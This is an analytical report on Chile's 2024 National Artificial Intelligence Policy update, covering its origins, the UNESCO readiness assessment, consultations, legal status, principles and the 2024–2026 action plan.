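# Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2024 update

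## Why Chile reopened its 2021 policy (2019–2024)

The 2024 update is the current text of Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy, which sets out the government's aims for developing, using and governing AI until 2031. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) wrote it, and President Gabriel Boric's government approved it by a supreme decree dated 11 April 2024. It replaces the first version, from 2021, and keeps its three-part structure. Most of the changes are in the part on governance and ethics. The state gazette, Diario Oficial, published the official text in January 2025 as *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”*.

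### Where the 2021 policy came from

In 2019 MinCiencia, a new ministry still setting itself up, worked with two other ministries to compare other countries' published AI strategies, mostly from the northern hemisphere. They also found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in Chile's public services. President Sebastián Piñera saw the results and ordered a national policy with an action plan. In September 2019, according to Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the ministry convened 12 experts to help write a base document. That same month the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation gave Piñera its own paper on the urgency of a strategy, and two academics who had led the writing of that paper joined the experts.

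The ministry consulted the public in two rounds. First it published a tentative table of contents and invited anyone to contribute. More than 1,300 people responded, another 400 met in regional working groups, and more than 5,300 took part in 15 webinars. These figures add up to the 7,000 participants reported in MinCiencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), though the preamble to the decree gives more than 8,000. About three-quarters of the 7,000 took part through the webinars, so probably far fewer debated the content. In the second round, from December 2020 to January 2021, 209 people and organisations commented on a full draft.

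The resulting policy had three parts, called axes (*ejes*). The first covered the enabling factors of talent, technological infrastructure and data. The second covered the development and adoption of AI in universities, companies and the state. The third, "Ethics, Legal and Regulatory Aspects, and Socioeconomic Impacts", covered everything from privacy and consumer protection to jobs, gender, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and the drafters admitted that it was probably the most mixed of the three. Within the policy's ten-year horizon, to 2031, they wanted Chile to exceed the average of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, on several AI indicators and to lead Latin America.

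Chile's 2021 policy was cautious about regulating AI. It acknowledged that the lack of rules left researchers and firms uncertain, but described the worldwide debate on AI rules as recent and far from finished. It proposed reviewing Chile's existing rules on fundamental rights to decide which to repeal or update. It also proposed a nimble institution that would advise the sector regulators, issue guides to good practice and explore regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where firms test products under relaxed rules. The text in Diario Oficial cited the rigidity of statutory rules as the reason for this approach, and called for a flexible framework and an "ecosystem" without too much regulation. The legislation it singled out was limited to pending bills to amend the laws on personal data and computer crime.

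In the ethics chapter, the drafters also worried about copying norms from elsewhere. They cited a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, none of which came from Latin America or Africa, and wanted Chile to work out norms that fitted its own circumstances. They also promised to revise the text to match any international principles Chile signed later. Piñera's government signed the decree on 20 September 2021, and UNESCO's member states adopted one such set of principles, their standard on AI ethics, that November.

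### What changed in 2023

By early 2023, ChatGPT and other generative AI, which produces content such as text and images on request, had reached ordinary users. Aisén Etcheverry, who had worked on the 2021 policy, became science minister that year. Within a month she had called back the experts who had advised on the policy and added some new ones. In the ministry's press release, which Mediabanco republished, she said that in less than three years the focus had shifted from developing the technology to its social implications.

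The experts discussed automation and the Chilean labour market, AI making it harder to tell true from false, and near-term cybersecurity risks. They also discussed whether to regulate through general principles or more specific laws. Etcheverry left that question open. She said Chile first had to know what it was trying to regulate and should study the models of the European Union, the United States and China.

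The expert committee in MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) came from a fairly narrow group. Nine of its 11 members held university posts, and some of those nine also worked for public bodies or foundations.

Officials consistently attributed the reopening to rapid advances in AI. In early 2024, Maite Castro, the ministry's representative in southern Chile, said the pace of AI during 2023 had made an update urgent. Semanario Local reported that she mentioned ChatGPT in schools and universities, and people's fears for their jobs. When the update was launched in May 2024, Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026 ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024) likewise attributed the attention to governance and ethics to the arrival of generative AI. MinCiencia credited the 2021 policy's first years with a national AI research centre (CENIA), doctoral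 scholarships focused on AI and the country's first AI doctorate, and nobody in government presented the update as fixing a failure.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness test

The ministry turned to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, for the ethical content. In November 2021, 193 member states adopted UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation derives principles such as accountability, transparency and privacy from human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, and sets out policy measures for governments. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, wrote in the foreword to the agency's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) that the Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation is insufficient.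 That belief is hard to reconcile with the 2021 policy's fear of overregulation, so a government that wanted to align the two would have to rethink its approach.

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a long questionnaire that assesses how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. It covers five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. Ramos called Chile the first country to complete it. Foresight Consultancy ran the assessment and drafted the report, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity. MinCiencia coordinated the regional workshops and helped gather the information. The ministry therefore helped assess its own policy, which is reasonable for a planning exercise but less independent than an outside audit.

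The work had three stages: a diagnosis, a round of consultation and a set of recommendations.

UNESCO criticized Chile's laws most strongly. The personal data act dated from 1999, and Congress had since passed only four of sixty proposed amendments. Its penalties were too weak, it had too many exceptions for sensitive data, and no single authority enforced it. No law governed the state's purchases of AI systems, although the public purchasing agency had issued a model tender document in December 2022. Public bodies and companies did not have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and the law offered no specific redress to people harmed by one. Chile ranked 74th in the world in a 2020 cybersecurity index.

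Connectivity was Chile's strong point, with 4G or 5G coverage for 97% of the population and very fast fixed broadband. But in 2022 fast fixed networks reached 69.5% of urban areas and only 10.1% of rural ones. Computing capacity lagged. UNESCO counted 15 data centres, or 0.8 per million inhabitants, against 5.5 in Luxembourg, the leader. Spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, among the lowest in the OECD, and the assessors found six AI patents first filed in Chile. On an international index, attainment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) was 6.76% for women and 38.61% for men. Chile also had no specific policy on AI's environmental impact, on its use in preserving cultural heritage or on indigenous languages. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 63% of Chileans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 36% said such products made them nervous.

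Some of these numbers are uncertain. CENIA counted 4,103 Chilean publications on AI since 2012, while the OECD counted 13,627, using the same database but labelling papers differently. UNESCO found no data on other questions, such as the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. The legal findings are more certain, because anyone can check whether a statute exists.

Experts the assessors consulted also listed obstacles to making AI policy in Chile, including slow rule-making, tight budgets, gaps in officials' knowledge, and a four-year presidential term that hinders long-term planning. UNESCO was more optimistic about long-term planning because the policy had already survived a change of government in 2022.

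More than 200 people met in person in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online. UNESCO dates the sessions to June and July 2023, while according to the decree the RAM exercise ran from June to September. The groups used a method called backcasting, in which they imagined good and bad futures for 2050 and then worked backwards to the actions needed today to reach or avoid them. The organisers sorted the results by hand and with language-processing software.

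Each region discussed a single theme. In Antofagasta, in the mining north, 33 people in person and 21 online discussed work. They liked machines taking over dangerous jobs, feared that AI would replace people faster than they could move to new roles, and even considered a universal basic income. A group of 38 in Santiago wanted citizens to be able to understand and appeal against the state's algorithmic decisions, and doubted that ministries yet had the skills or equipment to use AI well. In Magallanes, in the far south, participants hoped for early warning of fires and worried about the electricity that large models consume. In Araucanía, 28 people in person and seven online discussed regulation. They feared that laws would come too late or become outdated too quickly, and they pressed for sandboxes, much as the drafters of the 2021 policy had done.

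**The recommendations.** UNESCO ended with twenty, each with a timeframe and a priority.

| Area | Recommendation | Timeframe | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Give urgency to the data protection and cybersecurity bills | 2023–2024 | High |
| Law | Create participatory, adaptive governance for AI regulation | 2023–2024 | High |
| Law | Try sandboxes in critical areas | 2024 | High |
| Law | Write ethical principles into state purchasing | 2024 | Medium |
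| Law | Use guidelines and directives where statutes are slow | Early 2024 | Medium |
| Policy and institutions | Collect better data on AI use | 2024–2025 | High |
| Policy and institutions | Develop AI strategies for local governments | 2024–2026 | High |
| Policy and institutions | Update the 2021 policy | 2023–2024 | High |
| Policy and institutions | Revise its action plan | Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Medium |
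| Policy and institutions | Strengthen the bodies that run the policy | 2023–2024 | Medium |
| Policy and institutions | Evaluate implementation early | 2024–2025 | Low |
| Skills and capacity | Teach AI from school to doctorate | 2024–2026 | High |
| Skills and capacity | Attract AI infrastructure and discuss its environmental impact | 2024–2025 | High |
| Skills and capacity | Assess effects on jobs and plan retraining | 2024–2025 | High |
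| Skills and capacity | Promote diversity and gender equality in STEM | Late 2024 | Medium |
| Skills and capacity | Train local officials and certify AI for government use | 2025–2026 | Medium |
| Skills and capacity | Set up a working group on AI and culture | 2024–2025 | Medium |
| Skills and capacity | Study public trust in AI | 2024 | Low |
| Skills and capacity | Encourage AI patents | 2024 | Low |
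| Skills and capacity | Join in international standard-setting | 2024 | Low |

UNESCO went further on AI legislation than the 2021 policy had. It advised the ministry to start discussing an AI bill with Congress and the public, and suggested the law might include impact assessments before AI is used in fields like health and justice, clear liability for harm, a ban on unacceptable uses such as mass surveillance without consent, and an independent body to check compliance. It still wanted sandboxes, and warned that over-regulation could make innovation more expensive.

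Oddly, the infrastructure item recommends both simpler permits for data centres and a working group to study AI's environmental harm. UNESCO also rated early evaluation as a low priority, even though it had found that Chile had no mechanism for tracking whether its AI programmes worked. MinCiencia therefore had little evidence of what the first version of the policy had achieved when it reopened it.

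The ministry was already updating the policy, and hoped to publish the new version by the end of 2023, when UNESCO recommended an update, above all to the third axis. The RAM therefore did not cause the reopening, but it gave the ministry a list of gaps and an international reason to close them.

### The online consultation

MinCiencia then consulted the public online about its draft changes from 15 January to 15 March 2024. It asked people to read the document first and consulted them only on the governance and ethics axis. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Public Consultation on National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024* lists proposed changes on ethical use in the public sector, climate change, children, work, gender, intellectual property and cultural heritage, among other topics. 640 people took part. The ministry wrote in the decree that their answers let it identify concerns and the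 level of agreement with the proposed actions, but the decree's summary gives no percentages for either.

Even with percentages, the result wouldn't represent Chilean public opinion. The participants chose themselves, and having to read a policy draft before answering puts off most people who don't already care about the subject. The ministry reported that of the 209 respondents to the consultation on the 2021 draft, 71.3% were men, 50.7% lived in the Santiago region, 37.8% had a master's degree and another 21.1% had a doctorate. Three regions sent no answers. The 640 participants in 2024 may have been more varied, but the design was much the same. The regional meetings have a similar weakness, and because each region discussed one theme, they can't show whether people in Araucanía and Antofagasta disagreed about regulation.

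Such consultations can catch problems in a draft. In the earlier one, some respondents objected that the text listed infrastructure before talent, as if buying equipment mattered more than training people. According to MinCiencia, the ministry agreed and reversed the order. One good argument was enough for that change, regardless of who made it or how few people agreed. The 2024 consultation was limited in scope, since the ministry did not ask about talent, infrastructure, data or the adoption of AI by companies and the state.

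### The Santiago Declaration and the Senate's report

The update also drew on work outside the ministry's own exercises. In October 2023, Chile, UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, held a ministerial summit on AI ethics in Santiago. Twenty countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, signed the Santiago Declaration for an ethical AI in the region. Etcheverry led the negotiations, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). La Región Hoy quoted her calling for a continental commitment to non-discrimination, algorithmic transparency and the protection of personal data. In the 2024 text in Diario Oficial, MinCiencia wrote that it hoped Latin America and the Caribbean would have a common voice on AI governance, returning to the 2021 complaint that others were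 writing the principles.

In 2024, MinCiencia also reviewed a report from technical working groups under the Senate's committee on future challenges and worked it into the draft. The same committee had urged the government in 2019 to write a strategy. This time its working group was called "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence".

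## What the 2024 text says and what force it has

### Adoption and legal status

Boric and Etcheverry signed Supreme Decree 12 on 11 April 2024, and Etcheverry presented the policy publicly on 2 May, with UNESCO's director-general attending. The Diario Oficial did not publish the decree until 28 January 2025, more than nine months after it was signed. In 2021, MinCiencia completed the same step in under eleven weeks. Chilean decrees of general content take effect on publication, so for the rest of 2024 the ministry was promoting a policy that had not yet formally replaced the old one.

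The policy runs until 2031 under the decree, although Semanario Local described it at its launch as a guide for the next four years.

Decree 12 is a supreme decree, an order that the president signs with a minister, without a vote in Congress. It approves the text of the policy and repeals Decree 20 of 2021. Ministries answer to the president, so they should follow the policy when they plan programmes and ask for money. A legal overview on the website Derecho Artificial places the decree under instructions for the public sector.

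The decree imposes no duties or penalties on companies, since doing so in Chile requires a statute. A firm that sold an opaque hiring system in 2025 did not violate Decree 12, though it may have violated labour or data protection law, which applies regardless of the policy. Because the policy was issued by decree, a later president can easily replace it by signing another, as Boric did with Piñera's version.

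### The definition, the objective and the principles

The 2024 policy uses the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, which is a computer system that infers from its inputs, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. These systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The 2021 policy used the OECD's earlier definition, in which people set the objectives and "content" was not among the outputs. The new definition therefore clearly covers chatbots and image generators, as well as systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. The glossary at the back of the gazette text still has the old definition. This inconsistency does little harm in a policy, but in a statute it would let lawyers dispute which definition applies.

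The objective also changed. In 2021, MinCiencia wanted to place Chile at the global forefront of AI. The 2024 objective, which sets no target ranking, is to encourage the ethical and responsible development and use of AI so that it helps drive a new model of development and growth.

Three cross-cutting principles apply to all the axes. The first is ethical and responsible use of AI, centred on people. The second is AI in the service of sustainable development, with attention to what each part of the country needs and can do. The third is cooperation with other countries and between the state, companies, universities and civil society. The 2021 policy had a separate principle of inclusive AI, which named indigenous peoples and sexual diversity. The 2024 update moves inclusion into the first principle and the third axis, which cover indigenous peoples only under the general phrase "ethnic communities"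 and do not mention sexual diversity.

Under the first principle, the text in Diario Oficial has seven guidelines:

- AI centred on people: systems serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and stay under adequate human control.
- Robustness and security: developers minimise foreseen and unforeseen harm, and systems resist tampering for illicit purposes.
- Privacy and data governance: systems comply with the privacy rules in force and use only data that meet standards of quality and integrity.
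- Transparency and explainability: people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and users learn how it reached its results and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and equality: diverse groups take part, and developers avoid discriminatory effects and biases that the law prohibits.
- Social and environmental wellbeing: people develop and use systems sustainably. The guideline is a single sentence.
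- Accountability: those involved in a system's life cycle bear professional responsibility for its impact.

These headings match, almost one for one, the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group advising the European Commission published in 2019. The match is a little awkward because both versions of the policy complain that the Global North has written the world's AI principles.

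The government also used similar headings in its AI bill. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation from Santiago's chamber of commerce, lists human oversight, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and technical security among the bill's guiding principles, and gives 7 May 2024 as the date the bill reached Congress. Only a law of that kind can make the principles binding on companies.

### How the guidelines compare with UNESCO's principles

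The UNESCO Recommendation has ten principles. Chile's text covers most of them somewhere, though not always among the seven guidelines.

| UNESCO principle | Nearest passage in the 2024 update | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Guideline on robustness and security | Covers harm, but has no test of whether using AI is justified at all |
| Safety and security | Guideline on robustness and security | Close |
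| Fairness and non-discrimination | Guideline on diversity; topics on gender and inclusion | Close |
| Sustainability | Second principle; environment topic | Close |
| Privacy and data protection | Guideline on privacy | Close, but only repeats the duty to obey existing law |
| Human oversight and determination | Guideline on people-centred AI | Asks for human control, but reserves no decisions for humans |
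| Transparency and explainability | Guideline of the same name | Close |
| Responsibility and accountability | Guideline on accountability | Speaks of professional responsibility, without audits or impact assessments |
| Awareness and literacy | Talent objectives; topic on children | Covered outside the guidelines |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Third principle | Close on participation, weaker on adapting rules over time |

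The biggest gap between the Chilean policy and the Recommendation is on proportionality. Under the Recommendation, a government should first ask whether an AI system is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim, and should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The policy does not rule out any use of AI. It covers how to build and run a system well, which assumes that someone has already decided to have one.

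The 2024 update is also weaker on accountability. UNESCO's member states asked for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. The update contains standards and recommendations on accountability in the public sector, but not the right of appeal that participants at the Santiago workshop wanted. The privacy guideline is similarly limited because the 1999 data act, which UNESCO had found too weak, was still in force when Boric signed the decree.

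The ministry may have saved the harder rules for the bill it was preparing at the same time. That would be sensible, but it would leave the policy with less content of its own if the bill stalls.

### Talent, infrastructure, research and adoption

The first two axes changed little. In its edition of the policy, MinCiencia marks each objective as new or carried over from 2021, and the only new one in these two axes is training officials and the public in the ethical use of AI.

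The 2024 update calls for teaching AI in schools, in technical colleges and across university degrees, as well as retraining workers and creating new ways to certify AI skills. It cites a 2022 survey in which 66% of companies planned to hire IT staff within a year. In 2021 the ministry aimed to match the OECD average for people with a master's degree or doctorate in AI, but the 2024 objective is only to have more experts.

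The Latin American AI Index (ILIA), which CENIA produces with the UN's regional economic commission, found that Chile had the fastest internet in Latin America but lacked sovereign high-performance computing for AI. The 2024 update quotes that finding and responds by encouraging public and private investment in such computing and forecasting demand for it, but it doesn't specify how much capacity Chile should have. It also scales back the 2021 ambition to become a technology hub for the southern hemisphere, aiming instead for a regional hub.

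According to the index, Chile publishes plenty of data but makes little use of it. The actions include clearer responsibilities for data inside the state, ways for companies in the same industry to share data, and wider access to scientific data.

The policy aims to raise Chilean R&D in AI to the OECD average or above. A footnote gives the OECD average in 2020 as 2.74 and Chile's figure as 0.33. These are evidently percentages of GDP spent on research of every kind, rather than on AI alone. Chile's percentage would have to rise roughly eightfold to reach the average. The policy also aims for joint projects between universities and companies, more international conferences in Chile, and accreditation rules that fit how AI researchers publish.

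According to the policy as published in the Diario Oficial, AI use in Chilean companies and public bodies is low and far from what its goals require, and reliable data on that use are scarce. The policy proposes training for company boards and business associations, incentives for industry, and better procedures for public purchases of AI. Its economic case rests on a 2018 Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could add one percentage point for every three points of growth in Chile by 2035. The ministry copied this estimate from the 2021 policy, and it predates ChatGPT by four years.

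### Governance and ethics, topic by topic

The third axis grew from six topics to ten. MinCiencia labels five of them as new: international work, the environment, inclusion, children and cultural heritage. But the 2021 policy already had an objective on AI and climate change, in its second axis, and an action on joining the international debate about AI principles. The ministry also labels all three objectives on work as new, although its 2021 text proposed labour market forecasts, support for people changing jobs and a review of labour law.

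The clearest change of direction is in regulation and institutions. The aim changed from "regulatory certainty" in 2021 to a comprehensive regulatory framework in 2024 that allows responsible research, development and use of AI while respecting fundamental rights. The law firm Guerrero explains in a client alert, *Actualización de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, that widespread use of AI has made a full legal framework essential.

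The actions are to update related laws, agree on minimum requirements such as transparency and accountability, involve citizens, write guidelines for the state's use of AI, and add ethical and transparency requirements to public purchasing. The purchasing requirements are the most likely to affect companies without a new law, because suppliers must accept a tender's terms to win the contract.

The 2024 text drops two specific proposals from 2021, the nimble advisory institution and the regulatory sandboxes. The 2024 topic with "institutions" in its title does not create any. Sandboxes appear only in the glossary, which defines the word in its computer security sense, as an isolated environment for testing software.

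Chile will promote cooperation on AI governance within Latin America and the Caribbean, seek alliances with leading AI countries and take part in debates on standards and certification. The main changes are the greater prominence of international work and the regional platform that the Santiago Declaration created.

**Environment and climate.** The policy says AI can help forecast fires and floods and save energy and irrigation water. It acknowledges that training large models takes a lot of electricity, but responds that Chile has abundant sun and wind. Its actions support AI for environmental monitoring, studies of the impact of AI infrastructure, and renewable energy to power that infrastructure. It doesn't discuss the water that data centres use for cooling, beyond a general reference to low resource consumption. The 2024 text drops the ministry's 2021 promise to review Chile's general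 environmental law for the energy efficiency of AI systems, and points to existing environmental assessments instead. It also drops a 2021 forecast that training algorithms would use half the world's electricity by 2030, a less important omission.

**Gender equality.** The policy's example is facial recognition, which makes more errors on women's faces, especially those of women of African descent, because white men dominate the training data. The ministry will collect indicators on women in AI research and industry, and wants their share in research to reach at least the OECD average. It dropped the same target for industry. The 2021 text also mentioned quotas and tie-breaking rules in favour of women, while the 2024 text mentions only actively promoting equal access.

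**Inclusion and non-discrimination.** This topic extends the concern with bias to rural people, older people, ethnic communities and people with disabilities. The policy gives the example of AI assistants that help blind people use the web but fail on badly designed sites if they haven't been trained to handle them. It proposes promoting tools for detecting bias throughout a system's life. The 2021 wording on gender bias was firmer, saying that the ministry would establish evaluation requirements, stricter for more critical uses, and build them into public projects.

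**Work.** The policy states as fact that 42% of business tasks will be automated by 2027. The figure comes from the World Economic Forum, which asked employers what they expected. The objectives are to anticipate changes in jobs, build digital tools that suggest retraining routes, and review labour law to protect workers' rights from technological change. The 2024 update drops the 2021 plan to create financial or other support for families while someone retrains.

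**Children and adolescents.** The 2021 policy covered children in one paragraph of its principles, and the 2024 update has a separate topic on them. MinCiencia drew on advice from UNESCO and UNICEF, and commits itself to advancing recommendations and rules for AI systems that involve children directly or indirectly, covering their data, discrimination, abuse, and physical and mental wellbeing. It also wants children to learn AI literacy and critical thinking from an early age. The update contains nothing specific on age limits or chatbots in schools, which were among the public's worries in early 2024.

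**Intellectual property.** The 2024 policy raises the questions of whether a machine can hold rights and whether the law should protect what it makes, but answers neither. In 2021 the ministry reported an apparent consensus that machines can't own intellectual property. The earlier objective was to encourage innovation, and the new one adds protecting creators' rights. These two aims conflict over whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted works, and the policy takes no position on that.

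**Culture and heritage.** The policy sets one objective and one action: open databases and research projects that use AI to preserve and promote Chile's heritage. The introduction mentions oral traditions at risk of disappearing but does not name indigenous languages, a gap UNESCO's assessors had pointed out.

Most of the topic "A safe digital ecosystem" continues the 2021 chapter on cybersecurity, covering AI in the national strategies, the state's response to attacks and staff training. The new objective concerns disinformation, digital violence and their effects on mental health, particularly among women and children. To address these, the policy proposes research funding and education, but no rules for platforms or synthetic images.

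The 2024 update has no counterpart to the 2021 policy's chapter on consumers. That chapter covered automated contracts, personalised offers and prices that differ by gender or religion, and called for fair and explainable algorithms with internal checks. The general guidelines on transparency and discrimination still apply to shops and banks, but the policy no longer includes any action aimed at them.

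### How firm the commitments are

The gazette text contains 86 actions. Forty-four of them, including 23 of the 39 in the governance and ethics axis, begin with "promote", "encourage", "drive" or "incentivise" (*promover*, *fomentar*, *impulsar*, *incentivar*). Some of the remaining actions are firmer, such as modernising the rules on internet quality or creating indicators on women in industry. None has a date or a budget, and only one, on the national connectivity system, names a responsible ministry, in a footnote.

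Almost any action satisfies a verb like "promote". A single workshop, for example, would count as promoting the participation of under-represented groups in AI. The only numerical benchmarks in the objectives are the OECD averages for AI research and for women in AI research, and the policy sets no review before 2031 that would check progress towards either.

The wording seems to have softened late in the drafting. MinCiencia's edition opens with a summary table that doesn't match the chapters. In the table, Chile will reach the OECD average for economic growth from AI and for women in the AI industry, and will develop and implement a national strategy for anticipating changes in work. The chapters and the gazette omit the first two targets and replace the strategy with a general aim to explore impacts and "anticipate strategies". The table is probably left over from an earlier draft. On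 regulation, however, the table has the weaker wording, with the 2021 phrase about regulatory certainty where the chapter has the comprehensive framework.

The 2021 policy is also full of vague verbs, but it included a paragraph for each action on what the ministry meant to do, which gave critics something to check. The update has only one line per action. It also still lists the 2021 objective of creating indicators of AI productivity as work to be done, although the drafters say the policy has since helped to develop indicators.

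A ten-year policy can reasonably leave out fixed numbers, since one set in 2024 could look wrong by 2027 and changing it would take another decree. MinCiencia explains, in a sentence before the first axis, that the details are left to an updated action plan to be written "in the future". That sentence was out of date when the gazette printed it, because the minister had already presented more than 100 actions for 2026 at the launch eight months earlier, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reported.

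## The action plan and what came of it (2024–2026)

Etcheverry presented the action plan, which the gazette text still leaves to the future, three weeks after Boric signed the decree.

### What the plan contains

The ministry's launch announcement, published in English on the country-branding site Marca Chile as *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026* (2024), lists 177 measures and 14 ministries. A hundred of the measures, given as "more than 100" in the headline, had a 2026 deadline. The ministries had agreed to complete them during Boric's term, which ended in March 2026, leaving about 22 months. Government slides from 2025, in CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, give the same totals but call the measures initiatives.

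| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 70 | Priority actions in the 2021 plan |
| 185 | Initiatives in the 2021 plan |
| 86 | Actions in the text of the 2024 policy |
| 177 | Measures, or initiatives, in the 2024 plan |
| 100 | Those of the 177 due by 2026 |
| 14 | Ministries responsible for the 2024 plan |

The 2024 plan follows the policy's structure. Measure 1.2.1, for example, addresses better connectivity, the first infrastructure objective in the first axis, and has a target date of 2026. Some ministries took on verifiable tasks. The Ministry of Health was to set ethical standards for publishing health databases, and MinCiencia was to draw up an inventory of AI infrastructure. The Labour Ministry was to encourage employment with AI tools, a task as vague as most of the policy's own actions.

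Much of the 2021 plan was a list of suggestions, although it looks slightly bigger than the 2024 plan. Radio Antillanca reported 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives at its launch. MinCiencia's *Plan de Acción, Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* lists each initiative's name, aim, responsible body, status and starting year, but gives no end dates. Ideas that the responsible service had not confirmed have the status "recommendation". Of the 35 initiatives on talent, 23 were recommendations, ten were under way and two were finished. The 2024 plan was therefore an improvement, at least for the hundred measures with a deadline and a ministry's agreement.

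### Monitoring and money

At the launch, MinCiencia promised to check progress every six months. The closest thing to an official progress report is *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, which the ministry wrote in early 2026 for the incoming government. By its own account, MinCiencia built a network of AI contacts in 18 ministries and services, who reported to it regularly, and set up a website on the plan's progress. Ministers also met as an AI council for the first time in 2025.

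The handover report describes projects one by one, but its chapter on the plan doesn't say how many of the 100 commitments the ministries met. No separate tally has been found. This is odd, because regular reports from 18 institutions should have made the number easy to produce. The report also advises the next government to formalize the network, so the contacts probably depended on the goodwill of whoever ran each ministry. It recommends updating the plan for 2026–2028 with better metrics.

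Neither the launch announcement nor the handover report gives a total budget for the plan. Individual projects used whatever funding was available, including money from a lithium contract, the development bank CAF and a private foundation.

### One commitment followed through: buying AI

The 2024 policy has a line on introducing ethical and transparency requirements into public purchasing. The usual tool for this is a standard tender document. ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, writes the general terms, and each public body specifies what it wants to buy.

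ChileCompra has a model tender document for data science and AI projects. Its ethical and transparency criteria come from a project by GobLab, the public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. UNESCO's assessors noted a model AI tender document from December 2022, so the main instrument is older than the policy line it is supposed to fulfil.

GobLab has since added tools that a public body can use before or after it buys a system. One is a standard form for describing an algorithm, another measures bias, and a third guides officials through an assessment of the system's likely effects on rights. In a finance ministry press release, GobLab's director María Paz Hermosilla called the tools part of the policy's action plan and said they were ahead of the legislation. The state institute that pays pensions and social benefits has used GobLab's tools to document and evaluate its systems.

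MinCiencia does not say how many AI purchases were made under the standard terms, and it gives no example of a supplier who had to change a product because of them. It recommends making GobLab's tools part of the state's regular purchasing and auditing, which means they weren't yet.

Chile can make such terms compulsory. In 2024 and 2025, ChileCompra and the government's digital office updated the standard terms for buying data centre services, and rulings by the Comptroller General, who checks the legality of state acts, reinforced the duty to use them. These terms cover security, continuity of service and efficiency. The handover report describes no similar duty to use the ethical terms on AI.

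### Guidance for public bodies

The best-documented guidance is Circular 711, which MinCiencia sent to 309 state bodies, including the judiciary and both houses of Congress. *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a paper for Chile's Library of Congress reposted by Derecho Artificial, dates the circular to 11 December 2023, before both the 2024 update and the action plan. The handover report dates it to 2024. Gobierno Digital's *Plan de Acción*, the action plan for the state's data strategy, also marks a circular on ethical AI use as done, with a deadline at the end of 2024 and the finance ministry in charge. If this is the same circular, it has been credited to both plans, even though it predates the AI policy's action plan.

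The circular is nonetheless more practical than the policy. Under the circular, officials should first assess whether AI is the best way to meet the need, a test that the 2024 policy lacks. They should tell the public which AI tools they use, especially where fundamental rights are at stake, and involve citizens in the design. They should keep sensitive personal information out of generative AI tools that their institution has neither contracted nor developed. Guerra classes the circular as soft law, which guides officials without creating strict new legal duties.

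In August 2024 the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, added its own recommendations. They cover any computer system, with or without AI, that supports or replaces an official's decision. The council wants public bodies to proactively publish details of systems that affect fundamental rights, such as those that award subsidies, assign school places or help with inspections. It accepts some grounds for secrecy.

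In October 2025, the Supreme Court approved an ethics code for judges that allows AI to assist them but never to decide a case. For instance, an automatic transcript of a hearing is only a draft until the court has checked it. This code doesn't create legal duties either.

GobLab's public register of the state's automated systems grew from 50 systems in 2021 to 117 by 2025. Some of these systems help manage hospital waiting lists and social benefits. The register makes little-known practices visible, but a university keeps it, and nobody knows what share of the state's systems it covers.

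### Computing capacity

In 2024 MinCiencia and the state development agency Corfo invited bids to build supercomputing centres for AI. They offered up to US$7 million per project, paid from the state's contract with SQM, which produces lithium in the Atacama salt flat. The winners had to reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the public sector.

Corfo and the ministry chose two projects in April 2025 through a competition under the policy's line on computing capacity. The University of Chile leads one, with CENIA and more than sixty other institutions, and expects to serve over 700 projects in its first year. The technology company Tecnoera leads the other, in Viña del Mar, with two universities, and expects to serve more than 500 companies in its initial phase. According to MinCiencia, neither had received any money or started work when the ministry wrote its handover report, so the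 policy line had not yet produced any new computing power.

The National Data Centre Plan of December 2024 is further along. It partly fills the gap the AI policy left on cooling water, because MinCiencia commissioned criteria for assessing data centres' environmental impact, including their water and energy use. The environmental assessment service planned to publish them in January 2026. Officials also did preliminary design work on an "AI campus", a shared computing facility in the northern region of Antofagasta.

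### AI in schools

The 2021 plan had already recommended including AI in the school curriculum. In 2025 the Ministry of Education began updating the curriculum for secondary schools and state technical education, adding digital skills and AI modules. The handover report gives no date for when pupils will study them.

There is more evidence on teacher training. In 2025, about 200 student teachers at four universities took a 40-hour AI course developed by CENIA, the Kodea Foundation and a teacher-training university. The organisers assessed the student teachers' knowledge of technology, teaching and their subject, their ability to combine these, and their ethical skills. MinCiencia reports significant gains in all five areas, but not how large they were. It also says the course indirectly reached about 6,000 schoolchildren. That figure counts the pupils the student teachers worked with and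 does not measure what those pupils learned.

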